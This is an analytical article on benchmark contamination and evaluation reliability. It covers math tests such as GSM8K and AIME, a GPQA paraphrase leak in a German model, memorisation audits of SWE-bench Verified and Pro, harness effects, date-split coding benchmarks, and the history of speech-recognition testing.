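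The leading models' scores may have held up because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models could solve the new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and it would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone. If they are right, a model can have had the answers in its training data without its score being inflated, because it would have solved those problems anyway. The result for the leading models would then apply only to tests that are easy for them, and the same models could have gained a lot from leaked answers to problems they couldn't yet solve.

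Even the models whose scores fell most had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model over 25 times its size. GSM8K was roughly accurate about the progress of the best models up to 2024, but it overstated the progress of some small open models, making them look closer to the best than they were.

### Templates and their statistics

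A replica is expensive to write, and it can leak. Zhang's team had to send GSM1k to the servers of closed models, and it kept a few extra problems back in case developers trained on what they received. A template can produce new problems indefinitely. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates at Apple. One of the GSM1k problems, about a man called Lee who buys shares, shows how this works. Written as a template, with ranges invented here for illustration, it might read:

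> *{name}* buys *n* shares of *{company}* at *p* dollars each. At what price per share must *{name}* sell them to make a profit of *g* dollars?

$$n \in \{4,\dots,12\}, \quad p \in \{20,\dots,80\}, \quad g \in \{12,\dots,120\}, \quad n \text{ divides } g$$

$$\text{answer} = p + \frac{g}{n}$$

In one version of a templated problem, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make a total of $24, so he must sell them at $44 each. Another version might have Maria buy 8 shares at $35 each and want to make $56, so she must sell them at $42 each. The total gain must be divisible by the number of shares, which keeps the answer a whole number. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 versions of each of their 100 templates, making 50 tests of 100 problems, and ran 25 models on them.

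A model's score varied from one test to another. For Google's Gemma2-9B the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and for Phi-3.5-mini about 15. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the 100 original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drop as a hint of contamination. They also hypothesised that the models of the time couldn't reason logically and were reproducing patterns of reasoning from their training data, since new names and numbers wouldn't affect a system that followed the steps.

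Chance alone could produce this spread, so it isn't a sign that the models are unusually sensitive to wording. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any problem, whatever the names and numbers, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The gaps of 12 and 15 points are smaller than that, so they show only that the models made mistakes, which was already clear from their average scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores varied more when they made the problems longer, but this lowered the average too, and a score near 50% naturally varies more than one near 90%. On 100 problems, the standard error is 5 points at 50% and 3 points at 90%.

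The drop from the original problems is harder to dismiss. If each model were equally likely to score higher on the original or the new versions, 21 or more of the 25 would score higher on the originals only about once in 2,200 trials. However, all 25 models took the same 100 original problems, so their results aren't independent. If those problems happened to have slightly easier numbers than a typical draw, nearly every model would have scored a little lower on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the originals and checked that models could still do the arithmetic, so a large difference in difficulty is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

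The best evidence for contamination is that two quite different methods found drops in models from many of the same developers. Scores for Gemma2-9B, Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Mistral's Mathstral-7B fell more than most, while those for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama3-8b hardly fell. Zhang's team had found drops in the Phi, Mistral and Gemma families using problems written by hand. Harder numbers alone wouldn't explain this overlap between the two sets of results.

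Changing only the names in a problem affected scores less than changing the numbers. A model that had memorised the answers would show this pattern, because the old answer stays correct when only the names change. But a model that was unreliable at arithmetic could show it too, so the result doesn't help much to distinguish between the two explanations.

In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to each problem that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In the problem about Lee, the added clause might be that two of the shares came from his sister's broker. Scores fell by up to 65%, and showing the models examples with similar irrelevant details didn't fix this. The drop revealed a weakness in the models of 2024, but it doesn't measure tuning to GSM8K, because a problem with a misleading detail is harder than the original and a model could fail it without ever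 having seen the original. Most school problems contain only the information needed to solve them, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models had learned to use every number they were given.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the best models had nearly saturated the test in 2024 and it can't reveal much about their successors. For a loose comparison with more recent results, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, ran nine open base models on GSM8K and on a cleaned-up German version of it. Five scored higher in German, and the other four lost only 0.4 to 3.3 points. If the models had depended heavily on the exact English wording, most should have done clearly worse in German. But the German problems have the same numbers and answers, so a model might have transferred a memorised answer from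 one language to the other, and removing faulty problems probably raised the German scores a little.

### New competitions every year

School mathematics competitions provide new problems that were not written with AI in mind. The one best known among AI developers is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is for strong high-school students. Its organisers set two papers of 15 problems each year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing rarely works. The training data for a model trained in late 2024 could have included the AIME papers of February 2024 and their solutions, but not those of February 2025.

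*MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions held that year, checking the final answers automatically. It reported substantial progress in the models' mathematical ability, but also concluded that contamination had inflated scores on older competitions. The progress counts against Mirzadeh's broad hypothesis that language models only imitate reasoning they have seen. A model can't have memorised the answer to a new competition problem, though it can reuse a familiar technique, as a student would.

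Comparing one year's AIME with the next is a weak test for any single model, though. Each year's two papers have 30 problems in total, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 7.3 points, and the difference between two years has a standard error of 10.3 points. A 20-point drop from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 would still be just about within the range of chance.

Comparing many models reduces some of the noise but can't show whether one year's papers were harder, since every model takes the same papers. The scores of the students who sat them offer a partial check. If the students did equally well in both years and the models did much worse in the second, harder papers are a less likely explanation. But students and models don't always find the same problems hard, and a new problem can resemble an old one closely enough for a model to benefit from having seen the earlier solution.

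Microsoft AI (2026) reported in June 2026 that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, or about 29 of the 30 problems. When it was new, AIME 2025 served as a check on results from public tests, but by then its own problems had been public for sixteen months. The score may well reflect real ability, but the evidence for that has to come from later competitions or harder problems, such as those in research-level mathematics.

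The harness can affect a model's score as much as exposure to the problems. NVIDIA reports that its small model Nemotron 3 Nano scored 89.1% on AIME 2025 without tools and 99.2% with them. That 10.1-point gap is larger than the 8 points that the worst-affected models lost on GSM1k. Anyone who compared one developer's score with tools to another's without them could mistake the effect of the tools for a difference between the models.

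### Why rewording gets past a filter

Developers try to keep test questions out of their training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, they usually delete any document that shares too many *n*-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) with a benchmark. For example, a filter might delete every document that shares eight or more consecutive words with a test question.

Someone could rewrite the GSM8K sentence about James's letters as "Two friends each get a three-page letter from Maria two times a week." The longest run of words the two sentences share is "a week", so a filter that looks for runs of eight shared words would keep the new sentence, although the calculation and the answer are the same. If the developer lowered the limit to two words, the filter would delete almost all English text. A German translation would get through even more easily, since it may share only the numbers with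 the original.

A filter can instead compare meanings. It uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This catches many paraphrases, but someone still has to decide how similar to a test problem a text must be before the filter removes it. GSM8K's training problems, which developers may legitimately use, resemble its test problems in topic, length and difficulty. A limit strict enough to catch a test problem rewritten with new names and a different setting would also delete those training problems.

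Another obstacle is that outsiders usually can't see the training data. Wohnig and colleagues raise this problem with word-sequence audits and cite other work that tests the model itself. In one such test, GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden answers to MMLU questions 57% of the time, far more often than chance. This kind of test works best if the model has read the original wording. A model trained only on paraphrases may pick the correct answer without being able to reproduce the text, so it could pass both this test and the probability check that Zhang's team used.

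### Rephrased GPQA questions in a German model

In July 2026 a publicly funded German project had to withdraw its scores on GPQA Diamond for this reason. The benchmark has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Guessing gives a score of 25%. Finished models have almost saturated the benchmark. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of 1 September 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

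The German model, Soofi S 30B-A3B, is a base model, so its scores were far lower. A consortium of research institutions trained it between March and May 2026 on about 27 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that language models read, and released unusually detailed information about the data. In the last main stage of training, when developers typically use most of their best material, the consortium included a dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Droste and colleagues point out that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 had also used data derived from benchmarks.

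GPQA, however, has no training questions. Its makers published all the questions in a single file, which the hosting site Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The program that assembled QA-base selected files by their labels, so paraphrases of the test questions ended up in the dataset. People outside the project noticed this when inspecting the released data. Droste and colleagues confirmed it and wrote that checking the label "was our responsibility". They then found that the same mistake had let in test questions from TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

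The team had monitored the model's scores throughout training and seen nothing suspicious. During the stage that included QA-base, which made up only about 0.05% of that stage's data, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 points on MMLU's science subjects. The original report attributed the good GPQA results mainly to training on reasoning data, which was a reasonable explanation at the time. Droste and colleagues now acknowledge that when paraphrased questions are diluted in the training data, they inflate scores slowly, in a way that looks just like learning.

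Comparing Soofi S with Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, gives a rough idea of the inflation. Droste and colleagues ran the base versions of both models with the same prompts.

| Test | Soofi S | Nemotron 3 Nano | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4% | 33.8% | +9.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, in German | 41.9% | 37.4% | +4.5 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 75.9% | 74.8% | +1.1 |
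| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 51.4% | 51.6% | −0.2 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 78.8% | 77.8% | +1.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 81.0% | 64.2% | +16.8 |

Soofi S was barely ahead on the other tests of science and general reasoning, so much of its 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond was probably inflation. But it was far ahead in competition mathematics, and if some of that improvement carried over to physics problems, part of the GPQA lead was real. The test is also so small that the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points, and a lead of this size could occasionally arise by chance. A clean estimate of the inflation would require retraining the model without the GPQA paraphrases, or testing both models on new questions of the same kind.

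The GPQA scores also affected the averages that Droste and colleagues used to present the model. In the table that includes GPQA, Soofi S led Olmo 3 32B, the next-best fully open model, by 2.8 points on the English average and Nemotron by 1.8. The report also gives these leads as 1.5 and 0.6 points, apparently after the team removed the group of tests that included GPQA. If so, that group supplied nearly half of the lead over Olmo and two thirds of the lead over Nemotron, although it also included other tests. GPQA Diamond had even more weight in the report's main chart, where it was one of five equal parts of a "Capability Index". It accounted for about two thirds of the lead over Nemotron on that index, as calculated from the published scores.

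Independent testing would not have caught the error, because a model that has trained on the questions will do well no matter who runs the test. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA scores for leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own results and found that most agreed closely. So developers were generally reporting their scores honestly, but the agreement doesn't show whether the models had trained on the questions. Outsiders found the problem in this case because they could read the training data.

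Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated every model's average and released a corrected QA-base. Their program now checks each benchmark against a list of files approved for training, based on the original publications, which should prevent the same mistake. They also plan to search the final training data for word sequences from their tests. That search would catch questions copied word for word, but it could easily have missed the paraphrases that caused the problem, and would have been even less likely to catch the German ones.

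## SWE-bench: coding tests made from published code

The German team could repair its dataset by removing the questions it had included by mistake. Developers can't simply remove the answers to SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI programming, from their training data, because those answers are part of ordinary software that a coding model is supposed to learn from.

SWE-bench dates from October 2023 and consists of real repairs to 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each item starts from two public records on GitHub, the site where these projects keep their code. One is an issue, in which somebody reports a bug or asks for a feature. The other is the pull request that resolved it, a proposed change to the code that the project's maintainers accepted. For example, someone reported that Django, a framework for building websites, queried its database during a login even if the visitor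 had given no username. The accepted change added two lines that end the attempt if the username or password is missing. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe how such a pair becomes a test:

1. The evaluator takes the project's code as it stood just before the fix.
2. The model gets that code and the text of the issue, and writes its own change. It doesn't see the original fix, called the gold patch, or the tests.
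3. A program applies the model's change and runs two sets of the project's tests. One set failed before the fix and should now pass. The other passed before and should still pass, which shows that the change broke nothing else.
4. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Many of the original items were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Experienced engineers could complete about 90% of these 500 in under an hour, and nearly half of the 500 come from Django.

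The evaluator withholds the gold patch and the tests, but both are public on the pull request's page, and later versions of the project contain the repaired code. A developer can filter SWE-bench's own files out of its training data, but it would have to remove recent versions of Django and eleven other projects to remove the answers too. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so copies of the fixes have had years to spread.

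When SWE-bench launched in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the original items, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*. By early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 62.3% on the Verified set. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the record then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. On 1 September 2026 the top score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* was 97.0%, for Claude Opus 5, and the company had stopped running the test on new models. These figures come from different item sets and harnesses, so they aren't exactly comparable, but those differences can't account for most of the rise from 2% to 97%.

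### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

Progress had slowed by early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

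In 49 of the 82, the tests require a detail that the issue doesn't mention. One issue is a request for the code checker pylint to read type annotations when it draws diagrams. The tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In 26 more, the tests check for features that the issue doesn't describe. For example, an issue in the mathematics library SymPy reports one bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all three. The remaining seven have other faults.

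The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly gives 59.4% as the share of all tasks. The share could still be above 16.4%, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated only 5% to 10%. They examined 40 tasks that the five leading systems had all failed, judged 14 of them invalid, and extrapolated to the whole benchmark. Much of the disagreement is probably about how much a programmer should have to infer from an incomplete bug report.

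These faults lower scores by rejecting correct work, while memorised fixes raise them. The two also interact, because a model that remembers the original fix knows the details that an unfair test requires. Suppose a model can solve 95% of the 418 other tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 79.4%. An equally skilled model that also remembers the hidden details of half of the faulty tasks would score 87.6%. Near the top of the scale, a gain of 8 points could therefore come from memory alone.

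SWE-bench tests can also be too lenient, and OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find that fault because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests. They would have accepted the changes at a rate about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers may reject working code because it is badly organised, so undetected bugs do not account for the whole gap.

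### What three models could recite

To look for memorised fixes, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorised, and it could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

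All three models could reproduce some material, and OpenAI printed one example from each. They differ in how much they prove:

- GPT-5.2 got the number of the Django login task and part of its title. It named the right file and function and wrote the two added lines correctly. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another field name. That version would refuse some valid logins.
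- Claude Opus 4.5 got the number of a task in the astronomy library Astropy and a description of the change. It quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. However, these are lines that the fix deleted, so Claude could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy, and a model taking the test can read them in the code it is given.
- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task number. It recited details of the issue and the complete fix, including the line numbers. The fix corrects a pattern for valid usernames, and the issue as Gemini recited it already contains the corrected pattern, so remembering the fix would have added little.

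The examples show that the models had trained on this material, as Brand and Denain had thought likely in 2025, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI states that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it gives no figures for this and doesn't say how many tasks each model could recite.

The best evidence that memory affects scores comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and the release notes for 4.1 list it. If memory accounted for all 31 solutions, it added 6.2 points to the score.

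By September 2026 the best models scored far above the maximum the audit implied. If the 82 faulty tasks couldn't be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, solving 485 tasks, including at least 67 of the 82. Newer models may have memorised more fixes, or they may have become better at guessing what the tests required, such as the name `get_annotation`, which resembles that of a neighbouring function, `get_visibility`. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too quick to call a task impossible. An agent with internet access can also find the published fix, so evaluators block access to GitHub, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

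Scores by difficulty have also changed. Vals AI groups the tasks by how long human reviewers thought a fix would take. GPT-5.2 solved 89% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes and 38% of the 42 rated at one to four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 97% and 98%. Having memorized the fixes would narrow the gap between short and long tasks, so the similar scores could be a sign of memorization. They could equally mean that the model is good enough to solve both kinds, because a four-hour repair may no longer be difficult for current models.

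### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation when it probed models on Pro than on Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory on Pro.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined these in depth, and after a researcher's final check 200 counted as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. As in Verified, some tests were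 too strict, and some instructions left out requirements or misled the model. But the engineers also judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, was lenient tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

The best model's score of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones. It must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests could explain at most 69 of those. The model passed the other 36 or more despite overly strict tests or poor instructions, and the possible explanations are the same as on Verified.

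Scale AI also keeps a private set, built from companies' own code. According to the software vendor Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads both of Scale's rankings, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the private one. Chance is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap unless the private set has fewer than about 110 tasks. But Scale took the private tasks from different software instead of splitting one pool at random. That software may be harder to work on, and no model has had the chance to read it during training. Familiarity with well-known public projects is a real advantage when working on them, though it doesn't help a company whose code is secret. We can't separate these effects from exposure to the tasks themselves using one model's gap.

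### Did OpenAI want the test gone?

OpenAI competes with the companies whose models it probed. The Decoder pointed out a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those with open models. The audit's design favours OpenAI in one respect, because OpenAI started from tasks that o3 had failed and so looked mainly for faults that had lowered its own model's score. OpenAI also went further than its evidence when it concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement, because it never measured how much of the gains came from memorisation.

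However, OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified itself, and it reported that it first noticed the contamination in its own models. Anyone can check the faulty tests it described, since the issues and pull requests are public. Five months later, OpenAI also retracted its advice about the replacement, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to steer the field towards a convenient test.

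Others had reached similar conclusions. Brand and Denain rated the contamination risk as high eight months before the audit, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". In kmdupree's Hacker News thread, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a co-creator of SWE-bench replied that the benchmark was now saturated, as all benchmarks eventually are, and pointed to newer ones. OpenAI's motive is a good reason to doubt its claim about the size of the effect, but not to doubt the faults it documented.

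### How much the harness matters

On coding tests, the harness determines how a model can search, edit and run code, and how many attempts it gets. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, as these results from Brand and Denain, Vals AI and CAIS show:

| Benchmark and model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified: DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33% (Epoch AI's tools) | 57.6% (Agentless, reported by DeepSeek) | 24.6 |
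| Verified: GPT-4o | 23% (SWE-Agent) | 33.2% (Agentless) | 10.2 |
| Verified: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2% (custom harness) | 7.9 |
| Verified: GPT-5.5 | 76.4% (Codex) | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 6.2 |
| Pro: GPT-5.4 | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex) | 4.2 |
| Pro: GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex) | 14.7 |

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that the choice of harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that no other setup choice affects the score more. A developer's own harness isn't reliably the best one for its models. OpenAI's Codex raised the scores of OpenAI's models on Pro but seems to have lowered GPT-5.5's score on Verified.

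In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its own harness for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch retested the key models, and its chart now shows only results from the new version by default. If it had added the new scores to the old chart, the upgrade would have looked like a sudden advance in AI. The SWE-bench team and Vals AI avoid this problem by running every model in the same minimal harness, which makes models comparable but may understate what the best products can do.

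### Scoring by date

Evaluators can keep using published code if they record when it was published. In the date-split design, an evaluator scores a model separately on each month's tasks and checks whether its scores fall on tasks published after its training data ended. GPT-4's results on old and recent Codeforces problems were an extreme example of such a fall. To correct for later tasks being harder, the evaluator can subtract the average change in score, between the same two periods, of models whose training ended before both. LiveCodeBench, from 2024, was an early benchmark of this kind. It is a growing collection of short, self-contained programming problems.

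*SWE-rebench* (2025), by Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues at the cloud company Nebius, applied the design to whole software projects. Their program searches GitHub for accepted pull requests that resolve an issue and include tests, uses a language model to work out how to install each project, and keeps a task only if the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. This reduced about 450,000 pull requests to 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. They run every model five times in the same harness and mark any result that includes tasks older than the model's release.

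They compared scores on tasks from January 2025 with scores on tasks from March and April. Only GPT-4.1 dropped noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The percentages imply 117 tasks in the first period and 105 in the second, so the standard error of that drop is as much as 6 points, and chance could easily have produced it. Four models released in 2024 can't have seen either set, so their average gain of 1.9 points on the later tasks is an estimate of how much easier those tasks were. The other nine entries, all for models released after 1 March, barely changed on average. After adjusting for the difference in difficulty, exposure to the January tasks raised their scores by about 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero with so few tasks.

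The same models did far worse on the new tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 39.7% to 21.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 18.1% to 11.2%. Badertdinov and colleagues present this as a possible sign of contamination, but the two sets of tasks aren't equally difficult. People had checked every Verified task, while SWE-rebench relies on a model to judge quality. That model correctly judged whether a task's tests were sound in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Badertdinov and colleagues also warn that some SWE-rebench tasks may be unsolvable, which could lower scores.

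Unsolvable tasks matter less when the evaluator compares one month with another, provided their share stays about the same. But a date split, like a hidden test, can't be used to detect whether a model benefited from practising on similar tasks, such as the 21,336 that Nebius published for training.

### Gains from one model to the next

If leaked answers were driving the rise on SWE-bench Verified, each new model should gain more there than on fresh tasks. Four comparisons are possible:

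| Step | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on new SWE-rebench tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 to March 2025 version | +4.5 | −0.6 (105 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | +1.8 | +7.9 (48 tasks) |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | +2.4 | −1.6 (57 tasks) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | +6.6 | about 0 |

The DeepSeek figures come from Badertdinov and colleagues, and the other Verified gains from Vals AI. For the January 2026 tasks, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* gives Opus 4.5 43.8%, and the news site AI-Radar gives Opus 4.6 51.7%. Wizwand lists 52.9% for Opus 4.6, but AI-Radar attributes that score to Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The GPT scores on the February tasks come from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. TheWinCentral's *GPT-5.5 vs Opus 4.8 SWE-rebench results* describes Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as scoring nearly the same, though Opus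 4.8 used about a third less text per task.

In three of the four steps, the public benchmark score rose and the score on new tasks didn't. This is consistent with inflation, but the evidence is weak. If two models get different results on one task in five, the difference between their scores on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, or somewhat less when averaged over five runs. The apparent drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is about one task. The models may also have run with different amounts of reasoning on the two benchmarks. The Opus 4.8 result is the most suggestive, because a gain of 6.6 points on 500 tasks is very unlikely to be chance, but without exact SWE-rebench scores nobody can tell how much the gains on the two benchmarks differ.

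A single score can also miss an improvement. TheWinCentral reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 solved about the same number of SWE-rebench tasks at least once in five attempts. But the figure for tasks solved in all five attempts rose from 39 to 51, so the newer model was more reliable on tasks that the older one solved only sometimes.

More tasks would reduce the standard error. A dataset page by Andriushchenko (2026), a member of the SWE-rebench team, lists 860 tasks by June 2026, enough to lower the error in that example to about 1.5 points. But most of these tasks come from months that a 2026 model's training data may cover. Only about 50 new tasks are added each month, so an evaluator who wants only tasks the model surely hasn't seen has to accept a small test.

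Scores from different months also can't be compared directly. Opus 4.6 went from 51.7% on the January tasks to 65.3% on the February ones, though the model had not changed. The tasks were different, and AI Productivity reports that the team had also removed its 80-step limit and the worked demonstration it had previously given each model.

Over a longer period, scores rose at least as much on the new tasks as on the public benchmark. DeepSeek's model solved 21.3% of new tasks in spring 2025, and its successor V3.2 solved 60.9% of the new tasks in the February 2026 round, a rise of almost 40 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the same two models scored 39.7% and 67.6%, a rise of 28 points. The harnesses changed between the two scores on both benchmarks, and better filtering may have removed some unsolvable tasks from SWE-rebench, so the 40-point rise probably overstates the progress. Still, if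 memorised fixes had produced most of that year's progress on SWE-bench Verified, scores on code written after the models' training should have risen much less than they did.

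## Speech recognition: randomly drawn broadcasts in 1998, and models that repeat a test's mistakes in 2026

SWE-rebench scores are hard to compare from month to month because the tasks change. NIST, the American standards institute, had the same problem in the 1990s, when it tested speech recognition (the automatic transcription of speech) on new recordings every year. It wanted recordings that no participant could have trained on, but it also had to know whether each year's were harder than the previous year's.

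The 1998 test used American radio and television news. Under the rules in NIST's *The 1998 Hub-4 Evaluation Plan for Recognition of Broadcast News, in English*, it worked like this:

1. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects recordings and texts for language research, supplied a large pool of broadcasts.
2. NIST took about three hours of speech from the pool, in randomly selected segments the length of a news story. Half came from broadcasts between 15 October and 14 November 1996, and half from June 1998.
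3. Participants could not train on any news material from those weeks of 1996 or from after 28 February 1998. If they used private training data, they had to make it available to other researchers.
4. Everyone transcribed the same recordings. NIST released the correct transcripts only after the participants had handed in their results.
5. NIST removed capitals and most punctuation from both texts and counted the errors.

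The measure was word error rate, which is still the standard one. A program lines up the system's text with a reference transcript made by people. It counts the wrong words ($S$), the missing words ($D$) and the extra words ($I$), and divides the total by the number of words in the reference ($N$):

$$WER = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If the reference is "the vote is on Tuesday" and the system writes "the boat is Tuesday", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of five, so its word error rate is 40%. The program counts every difference from the reference as an error, even when the system correctly writes a word that the human transcriber missed.

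### Linking one year to the next

The random draw kept participants from preparing for particular stories, and the 1996 broadcasts helped in comparing the results with those of 1997. NIST had taken its 1997 test from the same weeks of 1996. Fisher, Liggett and colleagues (1998) explain in *Data Selection for Broadcast News CSR Evaluations* that they chose the 1997 test together with a statistically equivalent one for a future year. The 1996 half of the 1998 test was probably that set. If so, a lower error rate on it than on the 1997 test meant that the systems had improved, since the stories were about equally difficult. The June 1998 half showed how accurately the same systems transcribed stories with newer names and topics.

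Workshop notes titled *The Broadcast News Recognition Task* list 144 randomly chosen excerpts totaling 166 minutes, and give reducing variation between years as one aim of the selection. In 1999, NIST again linked its test to the previous year's by drawing half of it from the period that had supplied the newer half of the 1998 test, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *1999 HUB4 Broadcast News Evaluation English Test Material* (2000).

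One weakness of the link was that NIST allowed participants to develop their 1998 systems on the 1997 test, so they could prepare for the vocabulary of autumn 1996, such as the names in that year's presidential election. This preparation could explain some of the improvement on the 1996 half, but it could not have helped with news from June 1998.

In NIST's *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998), IBM's system had the lowest error rate, 13.5%, but the differences between it and the systems from Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI were not statistically significant. The best system in a 1995 pilot had an error rate of 27%, twice as high. That pilot used a single business programme, though, and no set of recordings links it to the later tests, so the halving is only a rough measure of progress. The best 1998 system needed about 2,000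 hours of computing to transcribe one hour of news. Among systems limited to ten hours, the best error rate was 16.1%.

### A public leaderboard and thirty private hours

Today's main public comparison of speech recognition models is the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, which the hosting site Hugging Face has run since September 2023. Anyone can download its main test recordings and their reference transcripts. It ranks models on English by their average word error rate over eight public test sets (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Open ASR Leaderboard*). In March 2026 it covered 86 systems from 26 organisations, and the ten best had average error rates between 5.42% and 6.05%.

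Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination. They rely partly on comparing each model's results across the eight test sets, since a suspiciously good result on one would stand out. This comparison wouldn't reveal a model whose developer had tuned it to all eight.

In May 2026 Hugging Face added 11 private sets of recordings, about 30 hours in total, to the Open ASR Leaderboard. They came from two companies that sell data for training AI. Appen supplied Australian, Canadian, Indian and American speakers, and DataoceanAI supplied American and British ones. About 10 hours are read aloud and the rest is conversation. *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that Hugging Face staff run every model on the recordings themselves and publish only averages, so that developers can't tune their models to one accent or supplier at a time.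 The private sets don't count towards the ranking unless a visitor switches them on.

Hugging Face left them out by default because developers may have bought similar recordings from the same suppliers. It asked both suppliers not to give clients the test data, but a developer could still gain from training on the suppliers' other recordings. Using two suppliers limits that advantage. The private sets are also only semi-private for commercial services.

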